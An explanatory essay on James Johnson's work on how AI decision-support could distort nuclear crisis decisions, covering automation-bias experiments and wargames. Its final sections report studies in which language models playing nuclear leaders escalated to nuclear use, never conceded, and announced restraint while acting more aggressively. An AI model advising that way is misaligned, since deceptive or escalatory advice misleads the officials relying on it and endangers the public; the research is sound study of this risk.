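# James Johnson on AI, nuclear signaling and inadvertent escalation

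## Who James Johnson is and what he argues

James Johnson is a strategic studies scholar at the University of Aberdeen who writes about how artificial intelligence affects the risk of nuclear war. He argues that AI systems that launch weapons are less of a danger than those that shape what leaders see in a crisis, how long they have to decide and what they think the adversary intends. A nuclear war could therefore happen even if people made every decision, because they would be acting in a hurry, on distorted information, after misreading the enemy's intentions.

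Much of the public argument is about launch authority, and Johnson disagrees little with others on that point. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), he described a broad but fragile consensus among nuclear experts and nuclear-armed states that machines should not make launch decisions. He objects that this consensus covers too little. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the military AI now in use consists mainly of decision-support systems, which gather information, interpret it or make recommendations but leave the formal decision to a person. If Johnson is right, a treaty that only banned machines from making launch decisions would leave much of the risk in place.

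### Career and works

Johnson directs strategic studies at Aberdeen and is a visiting scholar at Harvard's Belfer Center. He advises the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, so he has access to the institutions he worries about. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, funds his current project.

Johnson first developed the argument in 2020, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*. He held that even systems labeled "support" influence strategic choices, because they sort the intelligence on which those choices are based. In the abstract he calls such tools "fundamentally destabilizing" because they stand in for human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. In the body of the article he concedes that they are "not necessarily destabilizing" and says the danger is that planners may come to treat them as a cure for human error.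 This conditional claim is easier to defend and closer to what he has written since.

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), Johnson asked what AI would add to political scientist Barry Posen's late Cold War account of how wars get out of control. The book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) brought these themes together, with chapters on deterrence, inadvertent escalation, mistrust between rivals and wars that third parties trigger. It opens with a fictional "flash war" between China and the United States. *The AI Commander* (2024) is about the people who work alongside the machines.

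Three articles followed in 2026. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* deals with moral responsibility when officers rely on machine advice. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson examines generative AI that simulates an adversary's intentions, which he calls synthetic foresight. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, he argues that flexible and doctrinaire leaders will handle the same advice very differently. In mid-November 2026, his university page still listed his next book, *Machines at the Brink*, as forthcoming. The Belfer Center says he is developing the book there and that it is about decision-support systems in international crises. Over these six years, his attention has moved from missiles, drones and sensors towards the software that advises the people in command.

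### Deterrence, signals and the always/never rule

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. It depends on what the adversary believes, so a state with a thousand warheads can still fail to deter someone who doubts that it would use them. Deterrence can also fail when an adversary expects an attack whatever it does, because it then has no reason to hold back and may decide to strike first. A state in a crisis therefore has to convince its adversary both that it will strike if the adversary acts and that it won't otherwise.

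States send such messages through signals, which are statements or military moves that show an adversary what the state will do. Moves are hard to interpret. For example, bombers that take off and circle look much the same on radar whether the state is showing resolve, protecting them from being destroyed on the ground, or starting an attack. Johnson therefore treats escalation as primarily a matter of psychology and perception rather than hardware.

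Leaders receive warning of the other side's moves and give orders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a system of sensors, communication links, procedures and people. Satellites and radars detect launches, analysts interpret the data, and protected channels carry orders to missile crews and submarines. According to a figure Johnson cites, operators at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first indications of one.

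NC3 has to satisfy what specialists call the "always/never" rule. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. If they might not work when ordered, an adversary would have a reason to try to win by cutting the leadership off from its forces. A faulty circuit or a rogue officer could also start the war the weapons are meant to prevent, if nothing guarded against accidental or unauthorized use.

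The two requirements conflict. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can give submarine commanders advance authority to fire, a practice known as pre-delegation. This makes retaliation more certain, but it also raises the chance of a launch that nobody in the capital wanted. Both superpowers responded to the same fear during the Cold War by automating parts of their warning and command systems to protect their ability to strike back.

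But the rule only covers whether the weapons respond correctly to orders. Suppose a president sees a convincing but false report of incoming missiles and orders retaliation through the proper channels. The launch would follow the rule, because the weapons worked when ordered and were not used without authority. Johnson is most concerned about this sort of failure, which better locks on the warheads would not prevent.

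### Four kinds of escalation

Johnson borrows his definition of escalation from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. By this definition, a conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a threshold that at least one side considers significant. In the 2021 article, Johnson separates intentional escalation from three unintentional kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
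| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional | A state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, send a signal, test the adversary or avert defeat | A government that is losing a naval war explodes a nuclear weapon over empty ocean to show that it will go further |
| Inadvertent | A state takes a step it thinks harmless and the other side sees a serious threshold crossed | An air force bombs a radar to clear a path for its planes; the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack |
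| Accidental | Error, malfunction or unauthorised use causes the escalation | A bad software update sends a test missile into a rival's harbour during a standoff |
| Catalytic | A third party sets two states against each other | Insurgents paint drones in a neighbour's colours and hit an airbase with them |

In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson revisits the Cold War fear of a "catalytic" war, in which a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. This never happened, but he thinks the idea deserves another look because forged images and cyberattacks cost far less than a bomb.

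He also warns that the kinds overlap, and he has classified nearly the same scenario in two ways. In the 2020 article, a third party leaks false information about a state's mobile missile launchers, the rival believes it and escalates, and Johnson calls the result accidental escalation. The Modern War Institute essay uses nearly the same leak to illustrate catalytic war. The classification matters because the remedies differ. Better engineering and testing reduce malfunctions. To guard against a third party, states need ways to find out who was behind an attack and a line to the other capital. Neither approach does much about inadvertent escalation, the kind closest to Johnson's thesis, in which the equipment works, the officers follow orders and nobody outside interferes.

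### What he counts as AI

Johnson uses "AI" more broadly in some places than in others. In the 2021 article, he calls it an umbrella concept for applications that let machines emulate human abilities such as language, reasoning and learning. He then names the technical attributes of the software that he thinks bear on escalation: brittleness, opacity, bias, machine speed and vulnerability. In the article's notes, he also lists technologies that machine learning might enable or improve, among them robotics, quantum computing, 3D printing and 5G networks. His usage in the book is broader still. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an admiring review, he uses "AI" there as shorthand for AI and surrounding technologies, including cyber, space and nuclear technology and GPS.

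Johnson's *In the AI age, the world must work together* (2021) argues that AI in isolation has few discernible effects on nuclear stability. Instead, it amplifies trends already under way: faster weapons, shorter decision times, and the mixing of nuclear with conventional forces. This is why he also covers missiles and networks, since on this view an account without them would omit most of what makes AI dangerous.

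Still, such a broad use of "AI" makes it hard to tell whether the AI itself or the weapon it is part of is compressing decision time. A very fast missile that uses machine learning for guidance gives the country under attack less warning, but most of that loss comes from the missile's speed and would remain without the software. By contrast, if a warning system labels a weather rocket as an attack because its training data included nothing similar, the mistake comes from the AI.

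To judge whether, and by how much, AI makes a crisis worse, we would have to compare how the same crisis would go with and without the software, given the same weapons on both sides. Johnson's historical cases rarely allow that comparison. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister issued a thinly veiled nuclear warning on Twitter in response to a false report on a news site that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. In 2018, a mistaken phone alert told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. Both episodes support Johnson's premise that officials and publics react to false information before anyone has checked it, but they don't show that AI makes the reaction worse.

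Johnson also expects states' beliefs about AI to matter at least as much as what it can do. A drone swarm that could never disarm a nuclear power might still frighten it into raising its alert level. This is plausible, but it means that AI could count as a cause of instability even where it doesn't work, which makes the claim difficult to test. Johnson closed his 2022 essay with the principles that nuclear systems should be simple, robust and separate from conventional ones. These three principles would apply even to an arsenal with no AI in it.

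The 2026 work on synthetic foresight is narrower, which makes it better. It concerns one kind of software, which simulates what an adversary intends and how a crisis may unfold. Researchers can at least compare people who have such a tool with people who don't.

### Three claims that can stand apart

Johnson tends to combine his claims. In the conclusion of the 2021 article, he mentions tension, uncertainty, complexity and compressed decision-making in a single sentence. It helps to separate them into claims about time, threat perception and signals, since each could be true even if the other two were false.

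Johnson argues that AI speeds up surveillance, analysis and weapons, leaving leaders less time to decide. This could happen even if they understood the enemy accurately and its signals were clear. He also grants in a footnote that better tools may give commanders more time, and in 2020 he said that defence communities had overlooked this possibility. Earlier detection gives leaders more time, but an adversary can use the same technology to strike faster and reduce it. The net effect will depend on the two arsenals, so AI won't necessarily shorten decision time.

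Distorted threat perception is a separate risk because it doesn't depend on time pressure. A decision-support system could mislead a government over several quiet weeks because it makes errors, because someone has tampered with its data, or because officials accept its output without checking it themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Johnson again concedes that AI could also help by preventing false alarms, and that it could be especially stabilizing for countries with poor sensors. China, for instance, might become better able to tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one.

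The claim about signals concerns what passes between the two sides. Even leaders with a full day to decide and a correct count of every enemy missile might be unable to tell whether a patrol that turned towards their coast was carrying out a president's decision or a software routine. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Johnson added at a seminar on the book that a system would have to understand its own commanders as well as the adversary's people and possibly the adversary's machines. A signal can go wrong because the receiver misperceives it, but also because a machine makes a move that its commanders never meant as a message. In the second case, the other side may perceive the move accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion.

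The claims also require different evidence. Researchers can measure decision time, at least in exercises, but to study signals they need two sides playing against each other. Johnson's gravest warnings depend on all three effects occurring together, so that a leader has a false picture, no time to check it and no clear signal from the enemy to correct it. A more modest warning requires only one effect, and distorted perception is the easiest to study in a laboratory because the experiment needs only a person, a screen and a piece of bad advice.

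## Why machine advice could mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis

The 2020 argument in which Johnson explains why leaders might act on bad machine advice has five premises:

1. Support tools shape strategic decisions even when people make them.
2. People are slow to trust a machine, but once it has proved reliable they may follow it even against contrary evidence.
3. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't cure this. People who share a task with a machine tend to make less effort, as they do when they share it with colleagues.
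4. Almost no real data exist for training a nuclear warning system, so designers would have to rely on simulations.
5. Machines speed up a crisis until nobody has time to check their output.

The accepted manuscript's abstract says without qualification that such tools are destabilizing. In the published abstract, Johnson says they will be destabilizing *if* planners come to see them as a cure for human failings, and the premises support only this weaker claim. Johnson notes that people trained about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds, so a military could use these tools and still reduce the danger.

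The premise about data is also too broad. Armed forces have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches, so software can learn what a launch looks like. But armed forces have no recordings of a nuclear missile attack. Software trained on simulated attacks learns its designers' assumptions about how one would begin, and a real attack might begin differently.

### Does AI leave less time?

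The three minutes that Johnson cites for NORAD cover only the first assessment of a warning. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and weigh a response. Missile flight times largely determine that window, with or without AI. These figures show that time is short, but not that AI makes it shorter.

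AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide by helping the attacker. Boost-glide weapons fly little faster than intercontinental missiles, but AI-enabled guidance helps them manoeuvre around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. AI Frontiers estimates that this cuts the decision window to under ten minutes. On the defender's side, software that confirmed a launch in one minute instead of three would give leaders two more minutes. The extra time would help only if they used it to think, and a military that feared losing its missiles might fire sooner instead.

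Machine advice can also slow people down. Johnson's 2026 article on synthetic foresight cites a Taiwan crisis exercise, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, in which leaders delayed decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. He treats the delay as a danger, but it is also evidence against the premise that speed leaves leaders no time to check the advice, at least in a crisis that lasts days.

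*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) offers tentative evidence on how time pressure affects people who receive machine advice. Medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI assistance, and in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment for the machine's wrong one. Time pressure did not change this rate but seemed to make the errors larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics.

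In 2020 Johnson also gave a long list of ways in which AI could help:

- stronger protection of NC3 against physical attack, cyberattack, jamming and electromagnetic pulses
- better information for commanders in confused situations, and perhaps more time to decide
- better early warning and equipment testing, with fewer accidents
- fewer mistakes from fatigue, repetitive work and cognitive bias, and less risk of unauthorized use
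- drones that relay messages when satellite links fail
- better conventional capabilities, including cyber and air defence, jamming, target identification, control of autonomous platforms and logistics
- leaders with more confidence that no surprise attack is coming, who therefore have less reason to strike first

The item about fatigue and bias comes close to the belief Johnson warns against, that AI can correct human failings. The benefit is real, but it would also tempt planners to rely on the software too much.

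### When an alarm is probably false

Even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are mostly false. Take an illustrative system that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack. The meaning of an alarm then depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior probability. If the prior is *p*, the chance that an alarm is real is:

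0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

Suppose that in peacetime the chance of an attack at any given check, before an alarm, is 1 in 100,000. In 10 million checks there would be 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them but also give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance of attack. If the chance before an alarm is 1 in 100 in a severe crisis, 10,000 checks would produce 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, and an alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

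The machine is equally accurate in both cases, but the estimate of the adversary's intentions differs, and leaders get that estimate from other sources. If bad intelligence has persuaded them that they are in the second situation when they are in the first, they will treat a 1% chance as a 91% chance.

A second alarm from an equally accurate detector would raise the peacetime probability that the alarm was correct from 1% to about 91%, if the two systems' errors were independent. If both were trained on the same simulations, they might make the same mistake, and the second alarm would add little evidence.

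States also choose which error they would rather risk. According to Johnson, Chinese planners worry most about missing a disarming American strike, while the United States generally cares more about avoiding false alarms. In the example, a more sensitive setting that raised the false-alarm rate to 1% would lower the crisis figure from 91% to about 50%.

### What experiments show about automation bias

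Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. People who know a little about AI therefore seem to defer to it more than people who know nothing about it. But some switches were sensible corrections, so these figures aren't error rates.

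*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) later measured errors directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

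Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer. Military training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but the surveys were three years apart, and the public became much more familiar with AI in between.

Experienced personnel can also be too sceptical. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject machine advice even when it is good. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage and weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

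For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic deliberations. They trusted it more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, and operated under human control and international oversight. The survey measured stated attitudes rather than behaviour, but the responses don't suggest blind deference. Lushenko also criticizes Johnson for assuming that AI will automatically inspire trust, but this misreads the passage in question, where Johnson called for more attention to how designers build these systems so that they could earn trust.

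Accidents show that people can trust machines too much or too little. US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

So the claim that soldiers will simply defer to machines looks too strong, but the experiments may understate the risk in nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was often wrong. A nuclear warning system might be right for twenty years before a serious failure, and its users would have had little practice in doubting it.

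A president would also find the machine's advice harder to check. Participants in the aircraft study could look at the wings and tail, but a president can't inspect raw satellite data in the middle of the night. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewing AI-suggested annotations were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort.

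An organization can also create over-reliance that no test of individuals would detect. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures might require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants. Officers who followed those procedures would be obeying orders, whatever they privately thought of the software.

### Synthetic foresight

In his 2026 work on synthetic foresight, Johnson turns from software that detects attacks to software that simulates what an adversary intends. The simulations would influence leaders' prior expectations, and the false-alarm example shows how much depends on those expectations.

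Johnson describes three risks. First, planners may come to see unlikely paths to war as normal. If a simulator keeps producing a Chinese nuclear response to American naval moves, they may begin to treat that response as likely, although repetition adds no evidence. Second, software may make hostile intent seem more certain than it is, for example by showing an ambiguous convoy on a screen as a label and a percentage. Third, forecasts may create feedback loops. One side takes precautions against a predicted attack, the other sees those precautions as preparations for war, and its reaction seems to confirm the prediction.

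Johnson illustrates a feedback loop with a fictional Taiwan crisis in 2028. An American system estimates an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes, and US forces raise their alert level and disperse aircraft. A Chinese system then predicts an American strike, and China mobilizes its missile brigades. The American system raises its estimate to 95%.

That last increase in the estimate would be justified only if the mobilization were about four times as likely from a China planning to attack as from a China that wasn't. But a frightened China would also move its missiles once American forces went on alert. A sound forecast would account for the effect of America's own actions, so the estimate should have risen much less.

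During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders of an American first strike. According to Johnson, its input data were often biased, and the results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

The 2026 article offers theory and two fictional scenarios, not experimental data. Johnson developed the scenarios with help from language models, including ChatGPT, to see how such models portray a crisis. He says the harmful effects aren't inevitable and proposes wargames to test his ideas. He also recommends pauses for checking, like the time-outs doctors use before settling on a diagnosis.

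In 2024, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued more hopefully that AI can complement human judgment, because its detached analysis could help leaders understand how the adversary sees a crisis and notice more ways to show restraint. Johnson replies that systems which simulate intentions and escalation may narrow the options leaders see, because vivid scenarios make extreme outcomes seem plausible. Both effects are possible. Researchers could compare them in a fairly simple experiment by giving similar teams the same crisis, some with the tool and some without, and counting how many peaceful options each team seriously considers.

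### Foxes and hedgehogs

Johnson argues that flexible and doctrinaire leaders will treat the same advice differently. He borrows this distinction from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied expert forecasts. Tetlock found that "foxes," who draw on many ideas and revise their views more readily, forecast better than "hedgehogs," who interpret events through one big theory.

Such differences could help explain why we can learn little about a particular president from average rates of automation bias. But the direction of the effect isn't obvious. A hedgehog might reject a forecast that contradicted doctrine and embrace one that confirmed it. A fox might question the software more, or revise a judgment too readily each time the software's estimate changed.

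The abstract of the conference version, *Foxes and Hedgehogs in Human-Machine Decision-Making at the Brink* (2026), presents a framework and mentions no data. A straightforward test of the framework would be to measure people's thinking styles and then give everyone the same mixture of good and bad advice.

### Human control and machine influence

AI Frontiers reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a nuclear launch. Section 1638 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

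AI Frontiers argues that politics would keep machines out of these decisions even without such promises. Leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important choice of their lives, or to follow a machine against that judgment. Voters would also punish leaders who tried to hand over the decision. Militaries have little need for AI in nuclear targeting, since most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

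This argument is persuasive about launch authority and targeting, but less so about warning. Militaries do want AI to help detect preparations for an attack, which means searching large amounts of data for a few faint signs. AI Frontiers also accepts that AI is making *people* more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, misperception and faster weapons. On that point it largely agrees with Johnson.

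It is hard to tell from public evidence how far AI has entered NC3. AI Frontiers cites a study which concluded that nuclear command has used automation, but not autonomy, for decades, and that AI is unlikely to change it materially. But the US government wants more decision-support tools. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called for technology, such as machine learning, that would make strategic decisions faster and more effective. More recently, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that decision support and data integration were important to modernizing NC3. These plans and priorities don't show what is already in service.

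Conventional forces have gone much further in using AI. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Those commanders, along with intelligence agencies, could inform a president's view of a nuclear adversary, even if the missile-warning network contained no AI.

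Johnson answers those who rely on formal control with his first premise, that software can influence the launch decision even when the law reserves it for the president. A few international texts address this kind of influence. Under the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. A provisional UN text of May 2025 also calls for measures against this bias, but only for autonomous weapons.

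### Would authoritarian states automate first?

Johnson expects authoritarian states to be more willing to automate their nuclear forces, and names China, North Korea and Pakistan as examples. He thinks these states would worry less about the ethical problems. A ruler who fears a coup could use machines so that fewer officials need to be trusted. A government that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike might automate to make retaliation more certain.

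AI Frontiers expects authoritarian leaders to be less willing to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, may order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Published requests might omit secret projects, but this evidence does not support Johnson's view. He acknowledged in 2020 that open sources contained no clear evidence that China was using AI in its nuclear command, control and communications, or planned to.

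Russia fits his prediction better. In 2011 the commander of its missile forces confirmed that Perimeter, a Soviet-era system meant to ensure retaliation, was still operational, though its exact capabilities are unknown. But the United States also turned to automation during the Cold War, which suggests that a state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate may matter more than its form of government.

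The two predictions are also partly compatible, because a dictator who distrusts his generals might want machines to carry out his orders but not make decisions for him. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and all of them are secretive about their command arrangements, so the available cases can't show how much regime type matters.

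## Whether machines can send and read signals of threat and restraint

Software could garble signals between two governments at either end. In 2020 Johnson wrote that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. He argued that an algorithm pursuing a fixed goal can't empathize with people and so can't reliably work out what an adversary intends.

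Johnson's hard case is a state that shows resolve while trying to calm a crisis. In a standoff over a strait, for example, one state might move bombers to a nearby base and, on the same day, withdraw its warships and offer talks, to signal that it will fight if attacked but would rather not. An experienced diplomat would probably understand this. Software that scores each military movement separately might classify the bombers as a threat and the departing ships as a fleet getting clear before an attack.

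### Four claims about signals

Johnson makes four claims within a few sentences, and any of them could be true without the others. In the strait, they would look like this:

- A machine misreads a human adversary's signal. The rival's warning software treats the withdrawal of the warships as preparation for an attack.
- A machine misreads another machine's signal. The withdrawing state leaves patrol drones behind, programmed to keep their distance, and the rival's software mistakes their circling for a search for targets.
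- A machine sends a signal that its commanders did not intend. One drone follows a routine for inspecting unknown ships and heads for the rival's flagship.
- An adversary cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose a move. The rival's admiral sees the drone coming and doesn't know whether the offer of talks still stands.

Better training data might stop the software from misreading the warships, but it would not help the admiral, who saw the drone's approach accurately. To help the admiral, the state would need tighter limits on what its drones may do, or a phone line to someone who could explain.

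All four claims assume that sender and receiver need some shared idea of what is normal, which moves are threatening and who ordered them. Withdrawing the warships reassures a rival only if it knows where they usually patrol and believes that someone in authority called them back.

This premise is sound, but people can lack a shared context too. Sacks (2023) explains in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* that American military leaders separate deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an adversary to act. Chinese scholars tend to merge the two, and some Chinese military writers treat a limited use of force as a way to deter. American leaders could take such a strike for the start of a war, even if humans made every decision on both sides.

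Published doctrine may not settle such questions. According to Johnson, Russian strategists once proposed treating an attack on the country's early-warning systems as a sign of an impending nuclear attack, but the final version of the doctrine left this out. An American analyst or a program trained on the published text would have to guess whether Russian commanders still think that way.

### The torn-out steering wheel

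Governments might also automate their forces to send a signal. If an adversary knows that any attack will trigger a nuclear response that nobody can stop, it has a strong reason not to attack. Johnson objects that a state would find this hard to demonstrate before a crisis. He borrows an image from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can force the other to swerve by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. A state that automates its forces but can't prove it is like a driver who tears out the wheel but can't throw it out, and so gives up control without gaining anything.

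Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on belief. Suppose that yielding to a driver who goes straight costs 1, winning gains 1, both yielding gives 0 and a crash costs 10. Let *q* be the chance that the rival has torn out the wheel, and assume that an uncommitted rival always yields. The other driver's expected results are:

Yield: −1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = −*q*

Go straight: −10 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 11*q*

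Yielding is better when −*q* is greater than 1 − 11*q*, or when *q* exceeds 10%. Suppose the rival has torn out the wheel, but the driver puts the chance of that at only 5%. Going straight seems worth 0.45 and yielding −0.05, so the driver goes straight and they crash.

With these payoffs, the threshold is 1 divided by the loss from a crash. If that loss is 1,000, a 0.1% chance that the rival is committed is enough to make the driver yield. Suspicion that a state had automated its nuclear response might therefore be enough to deter, which weakens Johnson's objection. But the result depends on the assumption that an uncommitted rival always yields. If both drivers tear out their wheels, they crash whatever they believe. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could set off an automated response to an attack that never happened.

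A steering wheel on the road is easy to see, while a software setting is not. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels, programmed to attack anything that comes too close, and distinguishes four cases:

| | The defender has signalled this effectively | The defender has not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The vessels will do as programmed | A tripwire that both sides understand | The attacker doesn't know whether to believe in the tripwire |
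| The vessels are unpredictable | A successful bluff | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the most stable of these to be the tripwire that both sides understand. He suggests revealing new autonomous weapons in large exercises, although governments usually prefer to keep them secret. An exercise would prove that the vessels can attack without orders, but not that they are currently set to do so.

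Automation may still make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. Payne, whose own wargames appear below, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that suggest this. But automated threats show only resolve, not restraint. In the strait, an automated tripwire would attack a ship that strayed too close even if talks were going well.

### The wargame behind Johnson's claim

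Johnson's sentence about machines and de-escalation cites one source, RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. They ran a wargame set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalled that the team had wondered whether robots might just destroy one another while nobody much cared. Instead, the simulated fighting killed people, and the first deaths made the game far more tense. The machines escalated in ways the players hadn't expected and couldn't manage. According to RAND's summary, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were, much as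 Sacks later proposed.

RAND's summary lists the claim that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals under "implications for deterrence", separate from the insights from the wargame, so it looks like the researchers' judgment rather than something they observed in play. Sacks writes that recent wargames have shown this, which the summary doesn't support.

One game can show that a kind of escalation is possible and reveal problems that its designers had missed. Researchers would have to play the same crisis many times, with and without machines, to find out how often machines make it worse. RAND's report also covers only conventional crises, so it provides little evidence about how leaders would read signals once nuclear weapons were involved.

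### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026) provides more direct evidence in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which was scored as 1,000 on a scale the models couldn't see.

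At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and a random accident built into the game twice pushed a lesser strike by GPT-5.2 to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

The models sometimes misread signals, sometimes understood them and escalated anyway, and sometimes announced one thing and did another. These distinctions matter for Johnson's argument.

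The models often predicted each other fairly well. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But they also made some serious misreadings. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed that it was deliberate. Opponents used to GPT-5.2's restraint failed to predict its nuclear escalation when it faced a deadline. These cases support the claim that machines can misread other machines.

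In other cases, the model identified the danger and escalated anyway. Claude, playing against a copy of itself, described an extremely dangerous spiral in which further escalation risked catastrophe, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the grounds that backing down would show rivals everywhere that pressure worked. This differs from the failure of understanding that Johnson describes, but it would give a government receiving such advice just as much reason to worry.

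Announcements were also unreliable. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on 72–75% of turns, and Gemini on only 50%. Claude was dependable when little was at stake, then regularly did more than it had announced:

| Level of Claude's action | As announced | Less than announced | More than announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
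| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

A rival facing this pattern could fully understand an announcement and still be misled, because the announcement was deceptive. The same problem arises when human leaders bluff.

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and then showed it, and it won none of the four it played against the other models. Its opponents treated this restraint as a sign that they could safely push harder. A state that wants to calm a crisis faces the same risk, which is why the state in the strait moves its bombers as well as withdrawing its ships.

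### How far the games can be trusted

Payne's rules made calming a crisis especially hard. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so restraint usually meant losing territory. Both sides also moved at the same time, and according to the appendix, neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a nuclear campaign, while Gemini expected a conventional attack. Payne treats this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but the warning was truthful and came too late for Gemini to use.

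League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them describe their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson tested three set-ups with a few runs of each, so they can't say whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference.

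Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' tendency to escalate to their training texts. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while keeping their doubts mostly private. A model that has learned mainly from public threats may take the next one too literally, so the training texts could plausibly lead to misreading as well as escalation. Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence of how models behave, not of how people would.

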